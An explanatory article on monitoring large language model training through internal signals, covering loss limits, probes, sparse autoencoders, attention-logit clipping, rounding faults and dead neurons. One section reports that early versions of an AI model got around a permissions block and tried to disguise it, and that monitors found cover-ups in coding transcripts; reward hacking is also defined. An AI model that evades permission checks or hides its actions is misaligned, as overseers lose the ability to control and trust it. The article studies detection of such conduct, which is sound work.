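# Internal inspection as an early warning system during large training runs

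## What can be measured while a model is being trained

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Training a large model takes weeks or months on hundreds or thousands of processors. The people in charge follow it mainly through the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, and through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They can also use internal inspection, which means measuring the network's activations, weights or gradients rather than reading its output. Engineers use it to look for numerical faults, and safety researchers use it to look for new abilities and unwanted traits. Both hope to detect changes before they appear in the scores or the model's behaviour.

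### The stages of a run

Training happens in stages, and the data and objective change from one to the next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full timetable for an open 32-billion-parameter model. On a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished reasoning model.

| Stage | What the model trains on | Time for Olmo 3 Think 32B |
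|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code | about 44 days |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering | about 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, including many long documents | about 1 day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | example conversations with worked reasoning | about 2 days |
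| Preference tuning | pairs of better and worse replies | 18 hours per sweep of settings, spread over several days |
| Reinforcement learning | tasks for which a program or another model can score the answer | about 5 days |

In pretraining, the model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each next token. Midtraining and long-context extension continue this on selected text. Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict tokens, but on example conversations. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes the usual practice of counting only the assistant's replies in the loss, so that the model learns to write replies but not to predict what users say. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at tasks, a scorer grades them, and the training program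 makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The record of one attempt is called a transcript.

A run advances in steps, each of which processes one batch of text. Olmo 3 32B used batches of 8 million tokens, which makes nearly 700,000 steps of pretraining. At intervals the training program saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, so that the team can resume after a crash or evaluate the model at that point. The training runs for *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental language models, saved a checkpoint every 20 billion tokens. At Olmo's batch size that would be one every 2,500 steps, and an analyst who has only the checkpoints cannot date a change more precisely than that. Outsiders can study training because some developers publish their checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues released all their intermediate checkpoints, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) comes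 with checkpoints from every major stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### What loss and benchmarks leave out

The loss on one token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is 0.01 the loss is 4.6, and if p is 0.5 the loss is 0.7. The figure on the training dashboard is the average over all tokens in a batch or a validation set:

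L = (1/N) · (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N)

Suppose a new skill matters for one token in 10,000, and the probability the model gives the correct token in those cases rises overnight from 0.01 to 0.5. The average loss falls by 0.0004, a change nobody watching the loss curve would notice.

A smooth loss curve is very weak evidence that nothing abrupt has happened during training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, recorded the loss on individual validation tokens while they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed on a high plateau, dropped over a short stretch of training, and then stayed on a lower plateau. Different tokens dropped at different times, many early and progressively fewer later, and together these drops added up to the familiar smooth curve. The same token also tended to drop at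 about the same time in runs with different random seeds, which suggests that the drops were not noise. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, reached a similar view by grouping examples whose loss changed in similar ways. They found clusters that matched recognisable advances in arithmetic and English, though most such advances are harmless.

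In reinforcement learning, the main curve is the average reward instead of the loss. It has the same weakness as the loss and a second one, because it also rises when the model earns reward in a way the task's designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking.

Benchmarks are more specific and can reveal faults. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes one in the training of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. The run looked healthy for two days. At about 1 trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens, the team found that the model's benchmark scores were lower than those of an older, smaller model at the same point in its own training. Because of a bug, the software gave the same random seed to every part of a layer split between GPUs, so the starting weights were correlated when they should have been independent. Loss was still falling and scores were still rising,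 only too slowly, and without the older model's checkpoints the team would have had little to judge them against.

The benchmarks missed a second bug in the same project because none of them tested for it. During fine-tuning, faulty code deleted the custom system message (the standing instruction that sets a persona or a rule) from every training example. The team found the problem by chatting with the model and asking it to play a pirate. Fixing the code did not change the benchmark scores.

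Evaluation also takes time and has a limited range. Ettinger and colleagues note that small models score no better than chance on many mathematics, code and multiple-choice tests, that noise can hide small differences, and that scores on some tests level off when the models' error rate nears that of the answer key. After 36 hours of supervised fine-tuning, they spent roughly 12 more hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints.

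### Activations, weights and gradients

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that pass information along a shared channel. For each token, each layer produces an activation, a vector of numbers. In Pythia-410M, a small model that researchers often use, the vector has 1,024 entries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the main channel, the residual stream, as a running sum:

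h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Here h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms it at each token separately. Each part adds its output to the residual stream, so information written at an early layer can remain readable many layers later. This makes the residual stream a natural place to take measurements.

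Activations vary with the input text, while weights stay fixed until the next training step changes them. The gradient gives, for every weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and the optimiser moves the weights the other way. All three are already in the processors' memory during training, so measuring them on the current batch needs no extra pass through the model. A checkpoint keeps only the weights and sometimes the optimiser's state, so getting activations from it requires loading the model and running text through it again.

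Some measurements, such as the size of the gradients and effective rank, can be taken without a theory of what the numbers mean. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions a set of activations uses. Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to find out whether an activation carries a particular piece of information.

### The linear probe and the sparse autoencoder

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from an activation. The linear version is

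p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

where x is the activation, w is a learned list of weights, b is a learned offset, and the sigmoid function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher collects activations from examples with known labels, say honest and dishonest answers, and fits w and b to separate them. Take an activation with three entries, x = (3, 1, 0.5), and a probe with w = (0.8, 0.4, −1.2) and b = −1. Then w·x = 2.4 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 2.2, adding b gives 1.2, and p = 0.77. For x = (2, −1, 0.5) the same probe gives p = 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first activation raises a flag.

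A high p means that the activation resembles the labelled examples. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show the model uses the information, and that the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the property. One check is to train a second probe on random labels. If the real probe is right 90% of the time and the random-label probe 85%, the 90% mostly reflects the probe's capacity to memorise.

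A probe finds only what its maker trained it to find. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and each direction is a feature. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this form:

- encoding: c = ReLU(Mx + b), where the rows of M are the features, each of length 1, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero;
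- reconstruction: x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …, the features added up in the amounts c;
- training loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …), where the second term charges for every bit of activity and so pushes most of the c's to zero.

Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary holds three features, f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation is x = (1.5, 2.0), the offsets are b = (−2.5, −2.5, −0.1), and α = 0.2. Then Mx = (1.5, 2.0, 2.5). After adding the offsets and applying ReLU, c = (0, 0, 2.4), so only the third feature is active. The reconstruction is 2.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, 1.92), which is slightly smaller than x. The squared error is 0.01 and the sparsity penalty is 0.48, for a total of 0.49. Using f₁ and f₂ instead would reproduce x exactly, but the penalty would be 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.70, so training favours the single feature. Later designs change the sparsity rule.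 Top-k autoencoders, for instance, keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero, which avoids the shrinkage in the reconstruction.

The features come without names, so a person or another language model reads the text that activates each one and writes a label, such as "legal terms and court case references". These labels vary in quality, and a monitoring report that relies on a poor one can misdescribe the feature. Cunningham and colleagues scored labels by how well a language model could predict a feature's activity from its label alone. The first five features in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 would be perfect.

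### Fixed prompts and training transcripts

One way to apply these instruments to a run is to put a fixed set of prompts through every checkpoint and plot the readings over time. A course page from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, suggests using 8 to 15 checkpoints, spaced closely at the start of training and widely later (steps 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and so on). *Represented but misread* (2026) applies the approach to post-training. It compares six base models with their finished versions and follows three of them stage by stage. It follows one of the three, Apertus 1.5 8B, through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, preference tuning and a final alignment stage.

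Because the prompts stay the same, any change in the readings comes from the model or from the instrument. The instrument is a plausible cause. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe or autoencoder fitted at one checkpoint degrades at another, a problem known as probe drift. The method also misses anything the prompts do not bring out.

The other way is to read activations on the transcripts that training produces. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), whose system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) has a section on large-scale monitoring of activations on reinforcement learning transcripts. Such monitoring covers the situations in which the model is learning, including ones nobody thought to write a prompt for. But the transcripts change along with the model. If a feature for deception becomes more active in week three, the model may have changed, or the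 task mix may include more bluffing games. Running the same transcripts through an older checkpoint helps distinguish these explanations, so a team that monitors transcripts still has reason to keep its checkpoints.

### Written reasoning is an output

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers also monitor that text. This is useful, but it examines the model's output rather than its internals, and the written reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer.

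The post *claude mythos system card preview*, which quotes the Mythos Preview card, reports that early versions of the model tried to disguise how they had got around a permissions block. Features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes, even where the outputs and the reasoning text were ambiguous. Anthropic concludes that the model was aware that its actions were deceptive. That claim seems stronger than the feature readings alone can support, given how features get their labels, but the readings did provide information that the text didn't.

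### Four tests of an early warning

Whatever the signal, four things decide whether it is worth having as a warning.

Lead time is the number of training steps between the internal alarm and the moment when loss, benchmarks or behaviour show the same problem. The SmolLM3 bug was present before the first step, and directly comparing the starting weights on different GPUs would probably have exposed it then, about a trillion tokens before the benchmarks did. This example relies on hindsight, and Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all published evidence of early warning does too, because researchers study the finished model, work out what to measure, and then go back through the saved checkpoints. A lead time found this way does not show that anyone would have known what to watch during training.

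The false alarm rate is the share of harmless checkpoints or transcripts that a monitor flags. It matters most when the problem is rare. Anthropic's offline monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. At a rate of one in a million, a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless transcript in a thousand would produce about a thousand false alarms for every real case.

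A missed case is a real problem that raises no alarm. A monitor that never fires has no false alarms but misses every problem, so neither the false alarm rate nor the miss rate means much without the other. Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms because someone must know about the problem independently of the monitor, usually from having planted it.

Finally, an alarm should lead to a decision. Barez and colleagues describe a loop in which the team chooses a quantity's acceptable range and the response to a breach in advance, monitors the quantity, intervenes if it leaves that range (for example, by changing the data or returning to an earlier checkpoint), and then tests the model again. They know of no published system that runs the whole loop at scale. When SmolLM3 fell behind, Hugging Face could not identify the fault from the low scores alone. The team found it within a day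 because they had already tested almost every other difference from the older model, and then restarted the run from the beginning.

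## Catching numerical faults before the loss moves

SmolLM3's correlated starting weights held the model back for a trillion tokens while its loss kept falling. Many numerical faults also begin without raising the loss. Processors store weights and activations with limited precision, so they round the result of almost every operation. Rounding errors mostly cancel when they fall on both sides of the true value. If they fall mostly on one side, each training step adds a little of the same error to the weights. The loss keeps falling because the rest of each update still improves the model. The gradient norm, the gradient's overall size, can look normal too, because it is one number for the whole network and the fault may affect only a small part of one layer. A badly chosen hyperparameter, such as the learning rate (which scales each update) or the batch size, can also do damage long before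 the loss rises.

When a numerical fault reaches the loss, the loss either spikes, which is a sudden jump that may subside, or diverges, which means it climbs and does not recover. The team can return to an earlier checkpoint, but any checkpoint saved after the fault began contains some of the damage.

### Spike detection on loss and gradient norm

The usual alarm is a statistical test. The stability monitor in OLMo-core, the Olmo project's training software (*Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.stability_monitor*), compares each new loss and gradient norm with the previous 128 values of the same quantity and records a spike if either is more than six standard deviations above its mean. If the loss has averaged 2.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the threshold is 2.22. The monitor also logs a "SpikeScore", the share of the last 10,000 steps on which either quantity spiked.

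This test catches jumps but can miss a slow rise, because the window moves up with the loss. Suppose the loss in the example starts to climb by 0.0005 per step. The window's mean trails the current loss by only about 0.03, while the climb widens the standard deviation to about 0.027, so the loss would have to be 0.16 above the mean to raise an alarm. After 1,000 steps the loss has risen by 0.5, probably without an alarm. *EnergyCal* (2026), a study of loss spikes in sparse models, instead requires the loss to exceed its rolling median by 0.5, by 20% and by eight standard deviations simultaneously. Persistently high loss can escape this rule too, so the study also reports the highest training loss and the final validation loss.

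Small fluctuations in the loss can give warning of a spike before it happens. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (Karlov and Kravatskiy, 2026) shows this in small transformers learning modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock). It measures the roughness of the loss curve, defined as the standard deviation of the step-to-step changes in log loss divided by the standard deviation of log loss itself. With a threshold chosen on other runs, an alarm based on roughness gave advance warning of all 23 spikes in the test runs. It also produced 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates. Modular addition is a toy task, but at that rate a run as long as Olmo 3's pretraining would have about 170 false alarms. Because this alarm needs only the logged loss, an internal monitor for spikes should outperform it to justify the extra work.

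The largest attention logit is the only internal monitor described below with published evidence from a very large production run. The evidence for the others comes mostly from smaller models in which researchers injected or provoked the faults.

### The largest attention logit

The attention part of a transformer layer consists of several heads. Within a head, each token has a query vector q and a key vector k. The logit for a pair of tokens is the dot product of one's query and the other's key, divided by √d, where d is the length of the vectors. The softmax function turns each token's logits into shares of attention that add up to 1. The number to monitor is the largest logit in head h anywhere in the batch:

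S_h = max over token pairs (i, j) of (q_i · k_j) / √d

Attention shares depend exponentially on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's gets about 7 times as much attention, and one whose logit is 10 higher gets about 22,000 times as much. When logits reach the hundreds, a head tends to put nearly all its attention on one token, and a small change in the weights can switch it to a different one.

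*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI used this number in a large training run. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token. Moonshot trained it with the optimiser Muon. A model learns more from each token with Muon than with the standard AdamW, but its attention logits explode more often. In a trial that trained a 53-billion-parameter model with plain Muon, the largest logit soon passed 1,000. According to Kimi Team, logits that large usually make training unstable, causing large loss spikes and occasional divergence.

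Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, combines the monitor with an automatic response. After every optimiser step, the training program does the following for each head:

1. It takes S_h from the forward pass it has just run.
2. If S_h is at most a threshold τ, set to 100 for K2, it changes nothing.
3. Otherwise it computes γ = τ / S_h and multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by √γ each.

If S_h is 400, then γ is 0.25 and both sets of weights are halved, so the same input would give a logit of 100. K2's attention design shares one part of the key among all heads, so the program leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full γ instead. It clips each head separately because the logits explode in only a few heads.

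During K2's training, the largest logit climbed to the cap (τ = 100), then settled into a lower range after about 30% of the steps, with τ unchanged. The model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. This is good evidence that clipping works at full scale, but weaker evidence about early warning. No second K2 was trained without clipping, so we can't tell whether or when the loss would have spiked, or how much lead time the logits would have given.

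Another team also can't simply copy the threshold, so the trend within a run seems a better guide than any fixed level. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a largest logit of about 4,800, with 26 to 28 of its heads exceeding 100, and that fine-tuning left the maximum within 1% of its starting value. In the driving model of *DriveZero* (2026), clipping at a threshold of 1,000 was enough to avoid the loss spikes that appeared without it.

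Bounded logits do not guarantee stability either. *Musec* (2026) compares optimisers on small NanoGPT models, where Moonshot's combination of Muon and QK-Clip oscillated or failed to converge at high learning rates.

### Biased rounding in FlashAttention

Most large runs compute attention with FlashAttention, an algorithm that processes the logits in small blocks and never writes out the full table. This saves a lot of memory but makes the largest logit harder to get. The routine keeps a running maximum internally, and a team that wants the number must modify the routine or recompute the logits. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, consider both options unacceptable in a large run. Moonshot evidently managed to get the number, so the objection applies mainly to teams that use the standard routine unchanged.

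FlashAttention can also be the source of a fault. For more than two years, users of nanoGPT, a small open training program, had reported that the loss of GPT-2 models could explode after several thousand steps when they used FlashAttention in BF16, a 16-bit number format with only 7 fraction bits. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, reproduced the failure in a 12-layer model and replayed the same batches in the same order while swapping out one component at a time. Replacing FlashAttention with standard attention in layer 2 alone restored stability, as did computing the output of six attention heads at higher precision.

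The cause was a bias in the backward pass, the part of training that computes the gradient. For each token, FlashAttention's backward pass uses a number δ that depends on the attention output. In the steps before the failure, BF16 rounding made the sum of these numbers consistently too high. Apart from sign and a constant factor, the resulting error in the gradient of the query weights is

error = Σ over tokens of (δ_rounded − δ_exact) · R_token

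where R_token is a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. These matrices were similar across tokens and training steps, so the errors accumulated in nearly the same direction. A small change to FlashAttention that removed the bias also removed the explosion. This fault arose naturally, though in a very small model.

*Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (2025) proposes catching such failures early by computing the cosine similarity between each input to a layer and the main singular vector of the layer's weight matrix, roughly the direction in which the layer acts most strongly. In a healthy layer, some similarities are positive and others negative. In the paper's method, nearly all of them having the same sign is a warning of an approaching loss explosion. Qiu and Yao used the measure to spot failing configurations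 sooner while they searched for the faulty component.

### Spectral concentration in weight updates

Huang and colleagues built a monitor directly from Qiu and Yao's mechanism. If M is the average error from one token at one step, the total after n of them is

nM + noise of order √n

Suppose each faulty operation adds a bias of 0.01 and a random error of about 1. After 100 operations, the bias totals 1 and the noise about 10. After a million, the bias totals 10,000 and the noise only about 1,000, because random errors partly cancel. As the bias overtakes the noise, recent weight updates should become concentrated in a few directions. This should be visible while the weights as a whole still look normal, since they mostly reflect training from before the fault.

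To measure the concentration, they subtracted the weights of 500 steps earlier from the current ones and computed the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the difference. These are the sizes of the change along its independent directions. One summary is the stable rank:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Four equal singular values give a stable rank of 4. If the largest is three times each of the other three, the stable rank is 12/9, or about 1.3. The paper's main measure is a form of effective rank, which takes the whole distribution of singular values into account.

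They also applied the measure to the product of the query and key weights, F = W_q W_kᵀ, because attention scores depend on the two matrices only through this product. To first order, the change in F is

ΔF_lin = ΔW_q W_kᵀ + W_q ΔW_kᵀ

The full matrix would be large, but its nonzero singular values can be computed from a much smaller one. On one accelerator, this cut the time for matrices of size 4,000 from 3.6 seconds to 124 milliseconds.

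Huang and colleagues trained one healthy version and three versions with injected faults of a mixture-of-experts transformer with 8 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active per token. In the faulty versions, they truncated two inputs to the backward pass, the attention output and its gradient, to 2, 1 or 0 fraction bits. They call these settings FB2, FB1 and FB0, and all three are much cruder than BF16 rounding. The number 1.75 stays the same under FB2, but becomes 1.5 under FB1 and 1 under FB0.

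| Fault | Loss turns upward | Step of the comparison | Shortfall in effective rank against the healthy run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB0 | near step 19,000 | 15,000 | about 13% in the query-key product |
| FB1 | step 36,000 | 35,000 | 16.6% in the weight updates, 25.8% in the query-key product |
| FB2 | no upturn reported | 35,000 | 3.5% in the weight updates, 9.9% in the query-key product |

FB0 gives the clearest warning. At step 15,000, the loss and gradient norm were still falling, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, was still rising. But the stable rank of the attention updates was only 51% of the healthy run's. Monitoring the stable rank of the weights or the size of the updates would have shown little, since these were 96% and 104% of normal. The drop in the updates' stable rank gave about 4,000 steps of warning before the loss rose. In FB1, the deviation also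 came before the loss rose, but the paper does not report when it began.

Huang and colleagues got these lead times by comparing each faulty run with an otherwise identical healthy one, which a team with a single large run does not have. They note that healthy updates can also be low in rank, but they set no alarm threshold and counted no false alarms. The deficit of nearly 10% in FB2, for example, might be an early stage of failure or something the model can tolerate, and without an upturn in the loss there is no way to tell which. In practice, a team would have to use a smaller run with the same software, or the earlier course of the same run, as its reference.

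### Router entropy in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large set of small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2 has 384 experts and uses 8 at a time, while the model of Huang and colleagues has 128 and uses 6. The router usually holds less than 0.1% of the parameters, but it decides which of the others take part. It gives each expert a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The proposed monitor is the entropy of these probabilities for each token, averaged over tokens:

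H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

With four experts, equal probabilities give an entropy of 1.39, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. The maximum for 128 experts is 4.85. If entropy falls towards zero, one expert dominates the result for each token, even though the router still sends the token to six experts.

Some developers instead track how similar the experts' router weights are. Huang and colleagues show that this measure can be misleading, because adding the same vector to every expert's weights makes them more similar but shifts all scores equally, so the routing does not change. Among released models, GPT-OSS-120B has an average similarity of 0.00 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 0.51, yet both have an entropy of 94% of the maximum. Counting the tokens each expert receives is not enough either, because the load can be perfectly balanced even when each token depends on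 only one expert.

For the router, Huang and colleagues varied the training settings instead of injecting a fault. They predict that random variance in the gap between two experts' scores grows with the square of the learning rate and shrinks in proportion to batch size. Cutting the batch from 384 to 24 sequences would multiply the variance by 16, and raising the learning rate tenfold would multiply it by 100. The runs mostly matched this prediction. At a learning rate of 0.01, entropy recovered from an early dip with batches of 384 but ended up much lower with batches of 96 or 24. An auxiliary load-balancing loss helped several runs recover, but entropy stayed low in the run with a learning rate of 0.05. The paper gives no lead time for these cases.

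A low entropy reading also has to be judged against a reference level. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a released model, has an average entropy of only about 49% of the maximum, and in its deepest layers each token uses a very narrow set of experts. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is by design or a by-product of training. An alarm calibrated on GPT-OSS would have gone off throughout the later training of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

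Using the two monitors together can help a team locate a fault, because each responded to a different kind of disturbance. Under the FB0 fault at step 15,000, the attention measure dropped by 13%, while router entropy differed from the healthy run by less than 0.6%. Switching the auxiliary loss on or off at the two lowest learning rates had the opposite effect, changing the router entropy curves by about 16% and the attention curves by less than 2%. This selectivity was shown only for these two kinds of disturbance in one model. The experiments did not include a fault in the data or the optimiser, which might affect both modules at once.

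### Trial updates and tests before training

A more general approach is to estimate how unstable the next steps will be, whatever the cause. *Transport Instability Coordinates for Early-Warning Tests of Training Loss Spikes* does this with "ghost updates". At a given step, the program freezes the optimiser's state and draws several small batches. It applies the update that each batch would cause, records how far the activations move and how the loss changes on a fixed set of inputs, and then discards the update. A statistical model uses these measurements to estimate the probability of a loss spike within a set number of steps.

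In transformers trained near a critical learning rate, this method predicted spikes better than loss trends, gradient norms, update sizes or elapsed training time did when every method was allowed the same number of false alarms. This test is fairer than a comparison with a healthy twin because it fixes the number of false alarms in advance and uses only information available at each step. However, the researchers provoked the spikes. The check on independently trained models used the small PolyPythias-410M and covered only outlier periods that researchers already knew about. *Taming Curvature* proposes a different general signal for billion-parameter transformers, a fast running estimate of the loss's curvature in the direction where it curves most.

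In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) test the network before the first training step. They run a set of inputs through the untrained model and, for each layer, fit a matrix A that approximately maps the activations entering the layer to those leaving it. The eigenvalues of A show how strongly the layer amplifies or damps different patterns. Over ten such layers, a pattern with eigenvalue 0.5 shrinks to about a thousandth of its size, while one with eigenvalue 0.95 keeps about 60% of it. The risk score is the share of eigenvalues with magnitude between 0.90 and 1.05. They reason that disturbances from large updates persist through the network when its layers damp little.

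This score separated diverging configurations from stable ones with an AUROC of 0.995, meaning that a randomly chosen diverging configuration had a higher score than a randomly chosen stable one 99.5% of the time. A related method, which penalises risky eigenvalues during training, cut the divergence rate from 66.7% to 12.5% at high learning rates in models without normalisation layers. It also allowed learning rates 50% to 150% higher.

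The AUROC probably overstates what the score would add to a large run. Kim and colleagues count a run as diverged if its loss ever exceeds 50 or its gradient norm ever exceeds 500. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8, so the loss criterion identifies complete breakdowns. The configurations also differed in their normalisation, and models with the common pre-layer arrangement never diverged in the main comparison. The score may therefore do well partly because it identifies designs that nobody would choose for an expensive run. The score can help rule out a bad design, but it cannot detect a fault that begins at step 100,000.

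### Combining several signals

Since each fault shows up in a different place, some researchers combine measurements. *A Proactive Reliability Metric for Detecting Failures in Large Language Model Training* (Fatima, 2025) adds up hardware errors, differences in gradient norm between processors, and drift in validation loss into one score. In models of 0.6 to 1 billion parameters, with faults injected halfway through runs of only 600 steps, the score gave about 255 steps of warning. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper gives the precision of its simulated tests as 95% in one place and 81% in another.

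In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) disturbed training with sudden learning-rate increases, noise in the weights and reversed gradients. They condensed many logged signals into a few learned variables. In runs that collapsed, these variables drifted together before performance fell, while no single signal was reliable across all the disturbances. The researchers found this order of events by looking back at runs whose outcomes they already knew, and they do not present it as a forecast.

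## Measuring dead units and collapsing representations

A run can be numerically sound and still use only part of its network. Some neurons may stop responding to any input, or the activations may collapse until they vary in only a few directions. The loss can keep falling in both cases. To check for these problems, engineers count the dead neurons and compute the effective rank of the activations. Both numbers are easy to plot, but they also change during healthy training, sometimes by a factor of two or three.

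### Dead and dormant units

The units here are the hidden neurons in each layer's MLP. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the incoming activation and passes it through a fixed function. Many older transformers use ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. A neuron is dead if its output is zero on every token of a large sample. It then adds nothing to the residual stream. Because ReLU is flat below zero, the neuron's incoming weights also receive no gradient, so training has no direct way to revive it.

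The number of neurons that appear dead depends on the sample size. Suppose a neuron responds to a rare chemical term and fires on one token in a million. It will appear dead in about 90% of random samples of 100,000 tokens and about 37% of samples of a million, but in almost no samples of 20 million. A dashboard that counts silent neurons batch by batch can therefore list many specialised neurons as dead.

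Most current models use smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, whose output is almost never exactly zero, so the analyst has to choose a cut-off. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, call a neuron dead if its output stays between −0.1 and 0.1 across a whole dataset. With a fixed cut-off like this, a layer whose outputs are all small can look dead when it is not. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead compare each neuron with the rest of its layer:

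s_i = (average of |h_i| over the inputs) / (the same average, taken over all neurons in the layer)

Here h_i is the output of neuron i, which is dormant if its score s_i is at or below a threshold τ. For example, a layer of four neurons might have average absolute outputs of 2.0, 1.5, 0.48 and 0.02. The layer's average is 1.0, so the scores are the same four numbers. The last neuron is dormant at τ = 0.1 but not at τ = 0.01. Published thresholds range from 0 to 0.1, so a percentage of dormant neurons is hard to interpret unless τ is also given.

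A useful neuron can also have a low average. In the same layer, a neuron that outputs 20 on one token in 10,000 and zero elsewhere would score about 0.002, although it may matter a great deal on that one token. Recording each neuron's largest output as well as its average helps avoid mistaking such a neuron for a dead one. The dormant score can also miss neurons that can no longer learn. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes this failure in a network with residual connections and layer normalisation. Transformers have both features, which is a reason to look at each neuron's gradient too.

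### Dead neurons in language models

The best-known figures come from OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text through them. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons never fired. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers handle a limited set of simple patterns, such as particular words, so a wide layer has more neurons than it needs. They could not rule out that some of the dead neurons respond to patterns too rare to appear in their sample. OPT-66B was a finished, working model, so even a very high count of dead neurons does not prove that a run has failed.

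Several newer models have almost no dead neurons by Singh and Sajjad's test, but dead neurons have reappeared in some models trained with Muon, the optimiser Moonshot used for Kimi K2. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) examined two of these models, the 8.3-billion-parameter Rnj-1 and the mixture-of-experts model Laguna-XS.2. It counted a neuron as dead if its share of the optimiser's update was under 1% of the average and its typical output was under 5% of the layer's median. Because the tests differ, the figures below are only roughly comparable.

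| Model | Neurons examined | Share dead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B (ReLU) | all layers | over 70% in some early layers | Voita and colleagues |
| OPT-6.7B (ReLU) | first layer; middle layer | 23%; 0.2% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Phi-2 (GELU) | first layer; middle layer | 21.5%; 0% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Llama-2-7B (SiLU) | first layer; middle layer | 0.05%; 0% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B (SiLU) | first layer; middle layer | 0%; 0% | Singh and Sajjad |
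| Rnj-1 (trained with Muon) | all layers | 1.1%, mostly in the first ten layers | Dewulf and colleagues |
| Laguna-XS.2 (trained with Muon) | first layer | 29% | Dewulf and colleagues |

In Rnj-1, 99.8% of the dead neurons were dead on all four test datasets, which covered web text, code and mathematics, so they were probably not just specialised for one kind of data.

Dewulf and colleagues attribute the deaths to how Muon builds its updates. Muon takes the running average of a matrix's gradients and sets all its singular values to about 1, which evens out the update across directions but not across neurons. In the matrices that feed the MLP, each row belongs to one neuron. If a neuron's recent gradients are close to zero, its row in the update is usually close to zero too, so the neuron tends not to recover. In their training runs, the distribution of update sizes settled after some early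 instability and then hardly changed, which suggests that a team should count dead neurons early. Their optimiser, Aurora, gives every neuron an update of equal size and prevented the deaths. At 1.1 billion parameters it raised the average over eight benchmarks from 56.0 to 57.2, but Aurora also changes the updates in other ways, so preventing the deaths may not account for the whole gain.

Laguna's small experts showed no dead neurons. Their matrices have more columns than rows, and for that shape Muon's updates are already even across neurons. A team training a mixture-of-experts model with Muon should therefore check the dense layers first.

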